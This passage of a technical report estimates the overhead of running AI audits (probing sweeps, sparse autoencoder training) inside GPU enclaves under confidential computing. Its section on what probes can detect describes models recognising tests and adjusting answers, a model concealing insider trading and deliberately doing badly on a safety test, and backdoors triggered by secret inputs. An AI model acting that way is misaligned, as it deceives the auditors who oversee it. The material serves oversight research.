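Slowdowns were larger in other tests. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented an H100 from Google Cloud and sent it a steady stream of requests. They report throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent for two models, relative to the slower, confidential run. The losses are 15.0 and 17.5 percent relative to normal speed, which is the baseline for the other tests here. In *EnclaveX* (2026), the overhead on a single H200 ranged from 35.0 to 62.8 percent and was highest with short inputs and small batches.

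Commercial interests may explain part of the spread. Zhu and Yin work for Phala Network, which offers computing in enclaves, and a grant from the GPU marketplace io.net and the IOG Foundation funded their study. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, and its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent for a large model on B300 machines but gives no training figures. Wang and colleagues work at Anonym, an advertising business owned by Mozilla, and have no obvious reason to want a low number.

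But software and workload probably matter more than who paid. NVIDIA ran a version of its serving software with fixes for confidential mode, and Asad and Grunseid found that such fixes alone could cut a loss from more than 30 percent to below 1 percent. An auditor's own training code is unlikely to have such fixes, so results for tuned inference software are a poor guide to how much that code would slow down.

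Training figures for a single GPU are scarcer. Yang and colleagues trained six image-recognition networks on an H100. With batches of 64 images, throughput fell by 24 percent on average and by 36 percent in the worst case. With batches of 1,024 images, the average loss was 7.3 percent. The cost model predicts this difference, since a larger batch means more arithmetic per launch. These networks are far smaller than a modern language model, so the percentages may not carry over, but the effect of batch size should.

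### Training on eight GPUs

Asad and Grunseid trained two language models on eight B200s with Megatron, NVIDIA's software for large-scale training. They work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in confidential computing. They controlled the comparison carefully by using the same machine and disks for each pair of runs, changing only the confidential-computing settings, and rebooting between runs.

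The first model was dense, so every token passed through all of its 41 billion parameters. It used bf16, a common format with two bytes per number, and tensor parallelism across all eight GPUs. Confidential mode lengthened a training step by 13 percent, from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. The second was a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. The GPUs held different groups of weights, called experts, and sent tokens to one another. Confidential mode lengthened its training step by 11 percent, from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds.

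The paper attributes the whole increase to encrypted collectives, but its numbers leave some doubt. The drop in bandwidth from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second makes an exchange take 19 percent longer. For this to lengthen the dense model's step by 13 percent, the GPUs would have to spend about 70 percent of a normal step on exchanges that don't overlap with computation. With the paper's summary figure of a 10 percent loss, exchanges would have to take up more than the whole step. A share of 70 percent is possible, because the run reached less than a third of the B200's rated speed. Launches or fixed delays may also account for part of the increase.

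They also trained the dense model in FP8, a format that uses one byte per number and should make the arithmetic faster. The step took 18.0 seconds in confidential mode and 14.5 seconds normally, an increase of 24 percent. Even without confidential mode, the FP8 step was slower than the bf16 step. This conflicts with their explanation that FP8 shortens the computing but not the exchanges, so the exchanges take up a larger share of the step. A more likely cause is that FP8 adds many small operations to rescale numbers, each with its own launch. Yang and colleagues saw something similar on the H100, where the extra conversions in mixed-precision training slowed confidential runs with small batches. For this kind of run, bf16 is the better choice.

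Verma and Drean found larger losses. They fine-tuned the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on eight H200s and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on eight B300s. Full fine-tuning lost 18.0 percent of its throughput on the H200s and 21.0 percent on the B300s. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter lost 32.3 percent on the H200s and 29.7 percent on the B300s. They ran each setting once per mode and typically measured 80 to 100 steps, so small differences between the figures mean little. Tinfoil sells services that run in enclaves, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

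A throughput loss of 18 percent means the same job takes 22 percent longer. The table converts all results to added time so they can be compared.

| Source | Hardware | What they trained | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 43B mixture-of-experts model, all weights | 11% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 41B dense model, all weights, bf16 | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 41B dense model, all weights, FP8 | 24% |
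| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B, adapter only | 48% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, adapter only | 42% |
| Yang and colleagues | One H100 | Six image networks, batches of 64 | 31% |
| Yang and colleagues | One H100 | Six image networks, batches of 1,024 | 7% |

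Differences in workload probably explain the gap between the two teams' results. The driver doesn't, because both teams used the same version on their eight-GPU machines. Asad and Grunseid trained their own models with software built for very large jobs, and their steps took 2 to 18 seconds. Verma and Drean used standard fine-tuning recipes, and the one for Llama used SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. With shorter texts, the GPUs do less arithmetic between launches.

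Encrypted links cannot be the only cause of slow training in confidential mode, because full fine-tuning still took 22 percent longer on the H200s, which exchange data in cleartext. Launches and the fixed delay per exchange are the obvious other candidates.

An audit will probably look more like the fine-tuning runs than the Megatron runs, because auditors adapt standard tools and often work with modest datasets. A job that normally takes three days would take about 3.4 days at the 13 percent overhead and 4.4 days at 48 percent. An auditor with a month could manage either, but one with only a week would notice the difference.

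### The 41-fold slowdown

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported a far larger slowdown in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. Confidential training on four GPUs took on average 8.68 times as long as non-confidential training, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a small language model by current standards. The team works at the University of Southern California and has no evident stake in the result, but it did not measure NVIDIA's multi-GPU confidential mode.

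When Lee and colleagues ran their study, NVIDIA had not released drivers that could place several GPUs in one enclave, so they wrote GPU programs to encrypt, decrypt and authenticate data, and added these steps to each exchange. They assumed that an attacker could tap anything outside the CPU and GPU packages, including NVLink. This threat model is stricter than that of Protected PCIe on Hopper and close to that of Blackwell, though Blackwell encrypts in hardware.

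Training times under the emulation were within 16 percent of those on a real H100 in confidential mode for image networks, and differed by 1.3 percent on average for language models. This comparison used only one GPU, so it tested the copies between CPU and GPU but not the exchanges between GPUs, which caused nearly all of the slowdown.

The setup also required a very large number of encryption and decryption operations, because it used data parallelism, in which the GPUs sum their gradients through a ring all-reduce. The n GPUs form a ring, and each divides its gradients into n chunks. In each of the first n − 1 rounds, every GPU passes a chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own values for that chunk. Each GPU then holds one fully summed chunk, and another n − 1 rounds pass these chunks around the ring. In every round, each GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives, so one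 all-reduce requires 2 × 2(n − 1) = 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations per GPU.

PyTorch, the software used in the tests, collects gradients in buckets and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full, even if other gradients aren't ready. With k buckets and n GPUs, a training step requires 4k(n − 1) operations. GPT-2 XL had 142 buckets, so on four GPUs it needed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations. ResNet-50, an image network with only five buckets, needed 60, and its training step slowed by a factor of 3.29.

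On real hardware, 1,704 operations would add only about 26 milliseconds, even if each incurred the full 15-microsecond delay that Verma and Drean measured for an exchange. Lee and colleagues report normal step times of 200 to 800 milliseconds on two GPUs. If the GPT-2 XL step took only 200 milliseconds, a 41.6-fold slowdown would add about 8 seconds, or nearly 5 milliseconds per operation. Each operation handled roughly 11 megabytes, so the emulated encryption processed at most about 2.3 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid measured 156 gigabytes per second for encrypted sums on B200s. The 2.3 figure is a rough estimate, but the gap is so large that the emulation itself is the most likely reason for the disagreement.

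The small batch size made the slowdown worse. To fit GPT-2 XL into memory, Lee and colleagues gave each GPU one training example at a time. The gradients are the same size however many examples a GPU processes, and for GPT-2 the exchange can reach 6 gigabytes. With a single example, each GPU had very little computation to overlap with that exchange. By comparison, the GPUs in the Megatron runs computed for seconds on each step.

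Lee and colleagues then showed how much the slowdown depended on the settings. With larger buckets, GPT-2 XL needed nine all-reduces instead of about 142, which cut the number of cryptographic operations on four GPUs to 108. The amount of data stayed the same, but the slowdown fell from 41.6 times to 3.03 times. On two GPUs, it was 1.62 times. Sharded training on two GPUs, which needs only five collectives per step, took 21 percent longer than normal.

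These figures are not reliable for estimating how much an audit would slow down on Hopper or Blackwell. Larger buckets are still worth trying on both, because every exchange has a fixed delay on the real hardware too. PyTorch sets bucket size with a single parameter, `bucket_cap_mb`, so an auditor can test several values in the first minutes of a run. The largest value won't necessarily be the best, because a GPU takes longer to fill a large bucket and then has less computation left to overlap with the exchange.

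## Probing sweeps

Most of the computing in a probing sweep goes into running the model to record activations, and very little goes into training the probes. The speed of a sweep in an enclave therefore depends mainly on how fast the model runs while other code reads its internals.

### How a sweep works

1. The auditor collects prompts and labels each one for a property. For lying, half the texts might contain a lie.
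2. The model reads the texts, and the auditor's code records the activations at chosen layers and token positions, such as the last token of the reply.
3. For every combination of layer, position and property, the code trains one probe on most of the recordings.
4. The code compares the probes on held-out texts that it did not use for training.

The usual probe is a logistic regression:

> p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

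Here x is the list of activations at one layer and position, which has 8,192 numbers in the 70-billion-parameter example used earlier. The probe learns a weight for each number (w) and an offset (b), and σ turns the weighted sum plus b into p, the probability that the text has the property. Training minimises the average of −log p over texts that have the property and −log(1 − p) over texts that don't. It usually also penalises large weights, because a probe trained on fewer examples than its 8,192 weights can fit almost any labels perfectly.

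A sweep trains one probe for each combination of layer, position and property, so 80 layers, 5 positions and 20 properties require 8,000 probes. Together, the probes have about 66 million learned parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the model.

When an auditor tests 400 probes, some will score well by luck. Suppose the activations carry no information about a property, and the auditor tests the probes on 200 held-out texts, half of them with the property. Each probe should get about 50 percent right, give or take 3.5 points, but the best of 400 independent probes would reach about 60 percent. Real probes on neighbouring layers give similar answers, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The auditor should therefore pick the best probe on one held-out set and report its score on another.

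### Collecting activations takes most of the time

If each of the 20 properties has 2,000 texts of 500 tokens, the sweep covers 20 million tokens. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 2.8 × 10^18 operations. One B200 running at a third of its rated speed would take about an hour.

Fitting the probes takes far less arithmetic than collecting the activations. Each pass over an example takes about four operations per probe weight, two for the prediction and two for the gradient. If the auditor trains on 1,600 of the texts for each property and goes through them 100 times, fitting all 8,000 probes takes about 4 × 10^13 operations. Collecting the activations takes more than 60,000 times as many.

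Fitting the probes one by one can still waste time, because they are so small that launching an operation takes longer than running it. With ten kernel launches per pass through the data, this approach makes 8 million launches. At the launch times Asad and Grunseid measured on one B200, these would take about 28 seconds normally and just over 2 minutes in confidential mode. The 400 probes for one property share the same texts and labels, so the code can instead train them together in one batch of matrix operations. This reduces the total to 20,000 launches, which take less than a second in either mode.

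The recordings take up about 262 gigabytes at two bytes per number, more than a B200 can hold. Those for a single property take up 13 gigabytes, which fits alongside the model's 140 gigabytes of weights. An auditor who works through one property at a time can train the probes on the same GPU and then delete the recordings, so they never cross the encrypted link to the CPU.

If the recordings have to go to the CPU, the size of each copy matters more than the total. At the speeds measured on B200s, copying 262 gigabytes in large pieces would take between 26 and 75 seconds. On a B300, however, Phala measured a fixed delay of roughly 330 microseconds for each small transfer. If a sweep copied each of its 16 million activation lists separately, these delays would add up to nearly 90 minutes, longer than the model takes to read the texts. With Asad and Grunseid's figure of 3 to 6 microseconds per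 copy, the total would be a minute and a half at most. Combining all the lists for one text into a single copy avoids the problem, since the delays for 40,000 copies would total 13 seconds even at Phala's rate.

These estimates assume the code keeps only five token positions per text. Keeping every token, as sparse autoencoders often require, would produce 26 terabytes.

### The GLM-5.1 test

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank on AI policy, worked with Tinfoil on the closest public test to a probing sweep in an enclave. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) had argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outside evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find hidden risks. Tlaie then tried the necessary tools in an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the results for Tinfoil in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*.

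Pour Demain ran the test on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, using a machine with eight H200 GPUs. At two bytes per weight, the model would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, but the GPUs have only about 1.1 terabytes in total. Pour Demain must therefore have used a compressed version, probably with one byte per weight. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the test put no company's secrets at risk.

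To read the activations, Pour Demain used vllm-lens, an open-source library from the UK's AI Security Institute that extends the vLLM serving software. The library attaches hooks to the model, which are short pieces of Python code that run when the model reaches a particular layer. These hooks copy out the layer's activations. The test measured how fast the model ran with hooks attached, because running it this way is the most time-consuming part of a sweep. McCann-Sayles and Verma do not report training any probes.

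Confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7 percent with unmodified vLLM and by 33.4 percent with vllm-lens. Each slowdown is relative to the same software with confidential mode off.

Other figures for the test are easy to confuse with these. McCann-Sayles and Verma's text gives the overhead for GLM-5.1 with hooks as 33 to 38 percent, but their table labels only 6.7 and 33.4 percent as GLM results. Those two figures are in brackets beside a full set of other measurements, which apparently come from a different model that they do not name.

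| Software | Unnamed model, confidential mode off | Unnamed model, confidential mode on | Added time, unnamed model | Added time, GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM without CUDA graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The top of the 33-to-38 percent range therefore seems to come from the unnamed model, and 33.4 percent is the figure to use for GLM-5.1. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme of an event held with Pour Demain, lists only 5 to 7 percent extra inference time for a model of this size, which matches the result without hooks. An auditor who used that figure to plan a hooked run would underestimate the overhead about fivefold.

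The GLM-5.1 run is early evidence that reading activations can work at full scale, but it covers only one part of the system Pour Demain proposes. That system would also let an auditor alter activations while the model runs, see which experts a mixture-of-experts model selects, and compute how the model's output responds to small changes in the input. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a very similar design. It says the underlying hardware is ready for production, but the layer that gives auditors these measurements still needs to be built and tested.

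### Why the hooks slow the model down

The hooks run in Python on the CPU. When a GPU replays a CUDA graph, it repeats the recorded operations without returning to Python, so the hooks would never run. vllm-lens therefore turns graphs off. The CPU must then launch every operation separately, hundreds of times per generated token, and each launch takes longer in confidential mode.

In the middle row of the table, with graphs off and no hooks attached, confidential mode slowed the unnamed model by 33.1 percent, nearly as much as the 38.3 percent with vllm-lens, so the hooks add a few percentage points at most. Verma and Drean saw the same pattern in ordinary serving, where turning graphs off raised vLLM's confidential-mode overhead by 25 to 35 percentage points.

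Losing the graphs slows the run more than the encryption does. With confidential mode off, switching from ordinary vLLM to vllm-lens raised the time from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds, about 3.5 times as long. Turning confidential mode on added another 0.6 seconds, or 38 percent. An auditor using this library on an ordinary machine would face the larger slowdown anyway, so only the 38 percent is due to the enclave. Compared with a provider's normal serving time, the two effects together make the run almost five times as long.

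The overhead could be higher on newer machines, because confidential mode delays launches more on Blackwell than on Hopper. Phala also reports that the same vLLM software loses about 10 percent of its speed on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26 percent on the much faster B300. A faster GPU finishes its arithmetic sooner, so a fixed delay makes up a larger share of the total time. The 33.4 percent measured on H200s may therefore be too low for a B200 running the same software.

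### Faster ways to read activations

McCann-Sayles and Verma attribute the slowdown to token-by-token text generation. Many sweeps don't need generation, because the auditor already has the texts and the model only has to process them.

Processing existing text gives the GPU much more work per launch than generating new text. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,200 launches to pass a batch through all its layers, or 15 per layer. At 30 microseconds each, close to the slowest rate measured on Blackwell, the launches take 36 milliseconds. If the batch contains 65 texts of 500 tokens, the arithmetic takes at least 2 seconds on a B200, so the CPU can issue the launches well before the GPU needs them. To generate one token for a single user, the GPU mainly has to read the weights from its own memory, which takes about 18 milliseconds, half as long as the launches. By this estimate,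 a sweep over existing texts should lose far less than 33 percent, even with graphs off.

Some sweeps need the model's own replies, for instance to test whether it lies under pressure. The auditor can split these into two passes. Unmodified vLLM first generates the replies with graphs on. Then, with the hooks attached, the model reads each prompt followed by its reply. In a standard language model, the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that token, so the second pass recovers the same activations apart from small rounding differences. This doesn't work for experiments that alter the activations during generation, because the changes affect what the model writes next.

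McCann-Sayles and Verma propose a different remedy, turning graphs off only for the layers with hooks, but leave it as future work. It would help an auditor who already knows which layer to read, but a full sweep puts hooks on every layer, so graphs would be off for all of them. The auditor could instead start with every fourth layer, which cuts the example to 2,000 probes, and then search around the layers that did best.

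It may also be possible to keep the graphs on throughout. Copying activations from one part of GPU memory to another is a GPU operation, so a graph can include it if the size and destination of the copy stay fixed. Python code would collect the results after each replay. This could keep the overhead of confidential mode low. Phala found that a single graph of 96,000 matrix multiplications took only about 0.1 percent longer in confidential mode on a B300. The auditor would have to write and test this code, and the provider would have to review it.

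Larger batches help too, though the published evidence comes from runs without hooks. On eight B300s, Verma and Drean found that confidential mode increased the time per generated token by 118 percent for a single request with a short prompt, and by 49 percent for 32 requests with longer prompts. Because the prompt length also changed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size. In a separate test on one B300 with eight requests at a time, the throughput loss was 22 percent with short texts and 11 percent with long ones.

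Batching should also reduce the slowdown from losing the graphs. Outside confidential mode, vllm-lens was only about 20 percent slower than unmodified vLLM when it processed 1,000 prompts with a 30-billion-parameter model and recorded one layer. The slowdown in the Tinfoil table was 3.5-fold. McCann-Sayles and Verma don't give their batch size, but their timings would be typical of a few requests at a time. An auditor can quickly measure how much batching helps by timing a few hundred prompts at several batch sizes before starting the sweep.

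### What probes can detect

Probes would be most useful where a model's behaviour in tests poorly predicts its behaviour elsewhere. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this is becoming common, because models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their answers. An auditor who sees only the answers may then miss deception that would appear in ordinary use. Similarly, *AI Integrity* (2026) says white-box methods can often detect backdoors (hidden behaviours activated by a secret trigger) that black-box testing misses. It recommends both kinds of test at every checkpoint during a model's development.

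The evidence for probes is strongest on deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest text, then tested them on more realistic situations in which Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probes scored a randomly chosen deceptive reply higher than a randomly chosen honest one 96 to 99.9 percent of the time. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat replies, they caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive replies.

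Those numbers show that probes can recognise deception, but not that a careful reader of the same replies would have missed it. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) tested this more directly by comparing monitors that saw only the text with monitors that also saw the probe's score for each token. The scores improved detection only weakly. This result is more relevant to an auditor deciding whether to negotiate access to the weights, and it makes the case for probes look promising but modest.

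Even a 1 percent false alarm rate is a problem when deception is rare. If 10 replies in 10,000 are deceptive, the probe will flag about 110 replies, about 100 of them honest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probes too unreliable to be a robust defence. In an audit, a flagged reply is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a finding.

A probe can also learn the wrong thing. If the deceptive training texts are longer or more formal than the honest ones, the probe may detect length or formality instead of deception, and it will still score well on held-out texts with the same flaw. Testing on a different kind of text is a better check, but deeper access did not always help Goyal and colleagues' probes pass it.

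Backdoors are even harder to detect, because a probe uses only the model's activations on the auditor's prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the activations may carry little or no trace of the hidden behaviour. An auditor also has to choose a property and find labelled examples of it before training a probe, so a sweep of 20 properties can easily miss a problem that nobody thought to include.

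## Training sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples, so it may turn up a problem that a probing sweep would miss. Training one is also a far bigger job than training the probes. The SAE in the example below has 2.1 billion parameters, over 30 times as many as all 8,000 probes combined, and it trains on hundreds of millions of activations or more. An enclave's encrypted links might be too slow to carry that much data.

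### How an SAE works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x, here a list of 8,192 numbers, into a much longer list z, whose entries are known as latents. The decoder then rebuilds x from z. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 SAEs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using a variant called TopK. In its basic form it reads:

> z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc))
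>
> x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec
>
> loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

W_enc and W_dec are learned weight matrices, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction for one latent. With 131,072 latents and k = 64, the SAE reconstructs each activation from at most 64 directions. The loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction.

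The loss does not reward directions that people can understand. Researchers hope that a network allowed only a few directions at a time will learn ones that match recognisable concepts, and it often does.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used another common variant, JumpReLU. It gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets any activation below it to zero, and adds a penalty to the loss for every active latent. The number of active latents can vary from token to token. The choice of variant makes little difference inside an enclave, because both variants rely on the same large matrix multiplications.

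### The training loop

1. The model reads a batch of ordinary text, and a hook copies out the activations at one layer.
2. The code puts the activations in a buffer and shuffles them. Tokens from the same document have similar activations, so training in reading order would feed the SAE long runs of near-duplicates.
3. The SAE takes a random batch from the buffer, typically 2,048 or 4,096 activations, and reconstructs each one.
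4. The code computes the loss and its gradients, and the optimizer adjusts the SAE's weights. The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. After many thousands of such steps, the auditor inserts the SAE's reconstructions into the model in place of the real activations and measures how much worse the model predicts text.
6. For each latent, the auditor collects the passages that activate it most strongly. A language model usually writes a short description of what they have in common.

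Getting the settings right can take several attempts. Some latents may never activate, which wastes capacity. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a suite of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, was trained with a second loss term to prevent this. He et al. instead started with k at 4,096 and lowered it to 50 over the first tenth of training. The Qwen team also discards activations of extreme size, many of which come from the first token of a text. In an enclave where both parties approve each version of the code, the auditor should make settings like these adjustable from the start.

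### Storing activations or streaming them

Lieberum and colleagues wrote about 20 pebibytes of model activations to disk, then trained SAEs from the files. They calculated that keeping the files for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than generating the activations once more. Keeping them also made it possible to retrain an SAE with different settings at any time. However, training a single SAE on a 9-billion-parameter model required reading more than 1 gibibyte per second from disk, so they set up shared servers that let several training jobs use each disk read.

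He et al. streamed activations to the SAE instead of saving them to disk. The model fills a buffer with activations, the SAE trains on them in random order, and the model refills the buffer when half of them have been used. With this method, one A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, can train an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter model. Saving the activations first would have required about 2 terabytes of storage and a disk speed of at least 500 megabytes per second. With streaming, however, training a second SAE on the same layer later requires running the model over all the text again. An auditor can avoid much of this repeated work by training several SAEs from one buffer at the same time, if they fit in memory.

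In an enclave, streaming activations requires GPU memory for the model, the SAE and the buffer at once, but barely uses PCIe or the disk. Storing them requires GPU memory for only the model or the SAE at any one time, but every activation must be written to disk and read back. On the way to disk, the GPU encrypts each activation, the CPU decrypts it, and the disk software encrypts it again. Asad and Grunseid found that disk traffic also passes through a second bounce buffer, which belongs to the Linux kernel rather than NVIDIA's driver. For each round trip, the CPU therefore performs four rounds of encryption or decryption and four staging copies.

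### A billion tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model

In the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, each token yields about 16 kilobytes of activations per layer at two bytes per number, which is 4,096 times the size of the token's ID. A billion tokens yield 16.4 terabytes for one layer. Sending that across PCIe once takes about 5 minutes at the unprotected speed of 51.6 gigabytes per second. In confidential mode, it takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabytes per second, or 78 minutes at 3.5 gigabytes per second.

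Producing the activations takes much longer. At two operations per parameter per token, the model needs about 1.4 × 10^20 operations. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need 97 hours. (The probing example assumed almost twice that speed for a B200, which would bring the total down to about 52 hours.)

The bottleneck is therefore the model, not the encrypted link. At this speed one GPU reads about 2,900 tokens per second, so a single layer produces only 47 megabytes of activations per second. Even at 3.5 gigabytes per second, the link could carry more than 70 times as much. Sending every activation to the CPU and back would add about 1 percent to the 97 hours at 10 gigabytes per second and under 3 percent at 3.5, even if the GPU sat idle during the transfers. So an auditor who is short of GPU memory can keep the shuffling buffer in CPU memory, as long as the code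 copies activations in large pieces.

Training the SAE takes less time than running the model. An SAE with 131,072 latents needs about 1.3 × 10^19 operations to train on a billion tokens, or 9 GPU-hours. This assumes six operations per parameter per token, which fits a measurement by Lieberum and colleagues. They processed a batch for an SAE with that many latents in 45 milliseconds on eight Google TPUv3 chips, at about half the chips' rated speed.

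Slow kernel launches should not matter much either. One training step on 4,096 activations keeps a GPU busy for about 130 milliseconds, while a few dozen launches take 1 or 2 milliseconds. The hooks turn off CUDA graphs, but large batches should hide most of the launch delay, as in a probing sweep over existing text. The published benchmarks of confidential mode don't include SAE training, so this conclusion is based on arithmetic alone.

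The auditor can save about half of the 97 hours by choosing a middle layer. The activations at layer 40 of 80 don't depend on the later layers, so the auditor can stop the forward pass there.

### Many layers and slow disks

The result is less favorable when the auditor collects activations from every layer, because the amount of data grows 80-fold while the model still processes the text only once.

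| One billion tokens | One layer | All 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 16.4 TB | 1.3 PB |
| Running the model | 97 GPU-hours | 97 GPU-hours |
| Training one SAE per layer | 9 GPU-hours | 715 GPU-hours |
| One PCIe crossing at 51.6 GB/s, unprotected | 5 minutes | 7 hours |
| One PCIe crossing at 10 GB/s | 27 minutes | 36 hours |
| One PCIe crossing at 3.5 GB/s | 78 minutes | 104 hours |
| Writing to a disk at 1 GB/s | 4.6 hours | 15 days |

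The PCIe times are for a single GPU. With eight GPUs, the computing and the PCIe transfers would each take about an eighth as long, but the GPUs would probably share the disk.

At 3.5 gigabytes per second, sending out the activations from all 80 layers takes longer than producing them, so the link becomes the bottleneck for collection. Training the 80 SAEs is still the largest part of the job, at 715 GPU-hours. A round trip across PCIe adds about 9 percent to the combined computing time at the higher speed and 26 percent at the lower one.

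Transfer time over the link would matter more if the SAEs were smaller or more efficient. An SAE with 16,384 latents trains on a billion tokens in just over an hour, about as long as one slow crossing of the link. Even without encryption, Lieberum and colleagues at Google found that moving data onto the chip took longer than the training step for their smallest SAEs. Code that skips inactive latents could cut the arithmetic to as little as a sixth of the original amount. A slow round trip for all 80 layers would then take about as long as all the computing.

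Disks are a more serious limit. Writing the activations from all 80 layers at 1 gigabyte per second takes 15 days, reading them back takes another 15, and few GPU servers have close to 1.3 petabytes of local storage. Even for one layer, storing activations saves no time if the disk reads slower than about 375 megabytes per second, because eight GPUs can regenerate them in about 12 hours. The speed of encrypted storage inside an enclave depends heavily on the host, so the auditor should measure it before choosing a design.

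The SAEs for all 80 layers don't fit in memory together, which complicates streaming. Eight B200s might hold 30 of them alongside the model, so the model would have to be run over the text three times. The extra passes add roughly 190 GPU-hours, which is preferable to a month of disk traffic.

For most audits, streaming is the better choice. It leaves no large store of activations to protect or delete, and it sends little data over the encrypted link. The lower traffic matters on eight-GPU Hopper machines, where exhausting the encryption counter crashes the job. Storing activations makes sense for one or two layers if the auditor has a fast local disk and expects to retrain several times.

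### Fitting the SAE in memory

An SAE with 131,072 latents and a width of 8,192 has about 2.1 billion weights (2 × 8,192 × 131,072). Training uses 16 bytes of memory per weight: 4 for the weight itself, 4 for its gradient and 8 for Adam's two running averages. The total is about 34 gigabytes.

Together with 140 gigabytes of model weights, this takes 174 of the 183 gigabytes on a B200. The remaining 9 gigabytes have to hold the buffer and temporary results. A buffer of a million activations, about the number Lieberum and colleagues shuffled together, would take 16 gigabytes by itself. The job might just fit with the buffer in CPU memory, but almost no GPU memory would be left.

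Loading only the layers up to the chosen one is a better solution. For a middle layer, that cuts the model to about 70 gigabytes, and the total of 104 gigabytes fits on a B200 or on an H200, which has 141. One H100 is too small even for half the model and the SAE. Using a single GPU means the job needs no links between GPUs. The provider may also prefer this approach because the enclave never contains the second half of the model. The auditor needs the full model for the final check in step 5, but that short run can use a larger machine.

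With eight GPUs, He and colleagues put a full copy of the model on each GPU and split the SAE across all of them. Each B200 would hold 140 gigabytes of model and about 4 of SAE. The same job fits on an H100 machine only if the model is split too, for example into two copies, each spread across four GPUs.

Splitting the SAE also keeps traffic between GPUs low. The GPUs mainly share the batch of activations and add up their parts of the reconstruction, and each exchange involves roughly 70 to 130 megabytes per step. If each GPU instead held a whole SAE and trained on different activations, the GPUs would have to sum 8.6 gigabytes of gradients at every step. At the encrypted speed measured on B200s, that would take about 55 milliseconds, more than three times as long as the computation. Lieberum and colleagues recommend splitting all but small SAEs for the same reason, which matters even more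 in confidential mode.

### How much text and compute published SAEs took

The amount of training text varies widely between projects. At the low end, *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on 500 million tokens each, using one H200 for a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. About 1 percent of the tokens came from examples resembling misaligned behaviour, and the rest from chats and general text. The project used its SAEs only to interpret directions found by other means, so it doesn't show that 500 million tokens are enough for an audit.

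*Qwen-Scope* is much broader, with 544 SAEs covering every layer of seven models that have 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Each SAE has about 32,000 to 128,000 latents.

*Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports actual running times for two small models, both trained on 80 gigabytes of text. An SAE for one layer of a 1.7-billion-parameter model took 116 GPU-hours on A100s, and one for a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 352. The longer run was for the smaller model, so its setup was presumably less efficient. This threefold difference is far larger than any slowdown confidential mode is likely to cause.

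The largest open SAE suites come from Google DeepMind. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with up to a million latents on models of up to 27 billion parameters, along with related networks that span several layers. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters.

The first *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al.) used 4 billion tokens for the narrowest SAEs, 16 billion for the widest and 8 billion for the others. The paper puts the total compute at over 20 percent of that used to train GPT-3, while Google DeepMind (2024) puts it at about 15 percent of that used for Gemma 2 9B. Both estimates come to around 6 × 10^22 operations, which would take one eight-GPU machine over seven months at the speed assumed above. An outside auditor cannot train such a full suite in an enclave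 and should plan to train SAEs for one or a few layers.

Training a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 7 hours on eight GPUs with 500 million tokens, and four and a half days with 8 billion.

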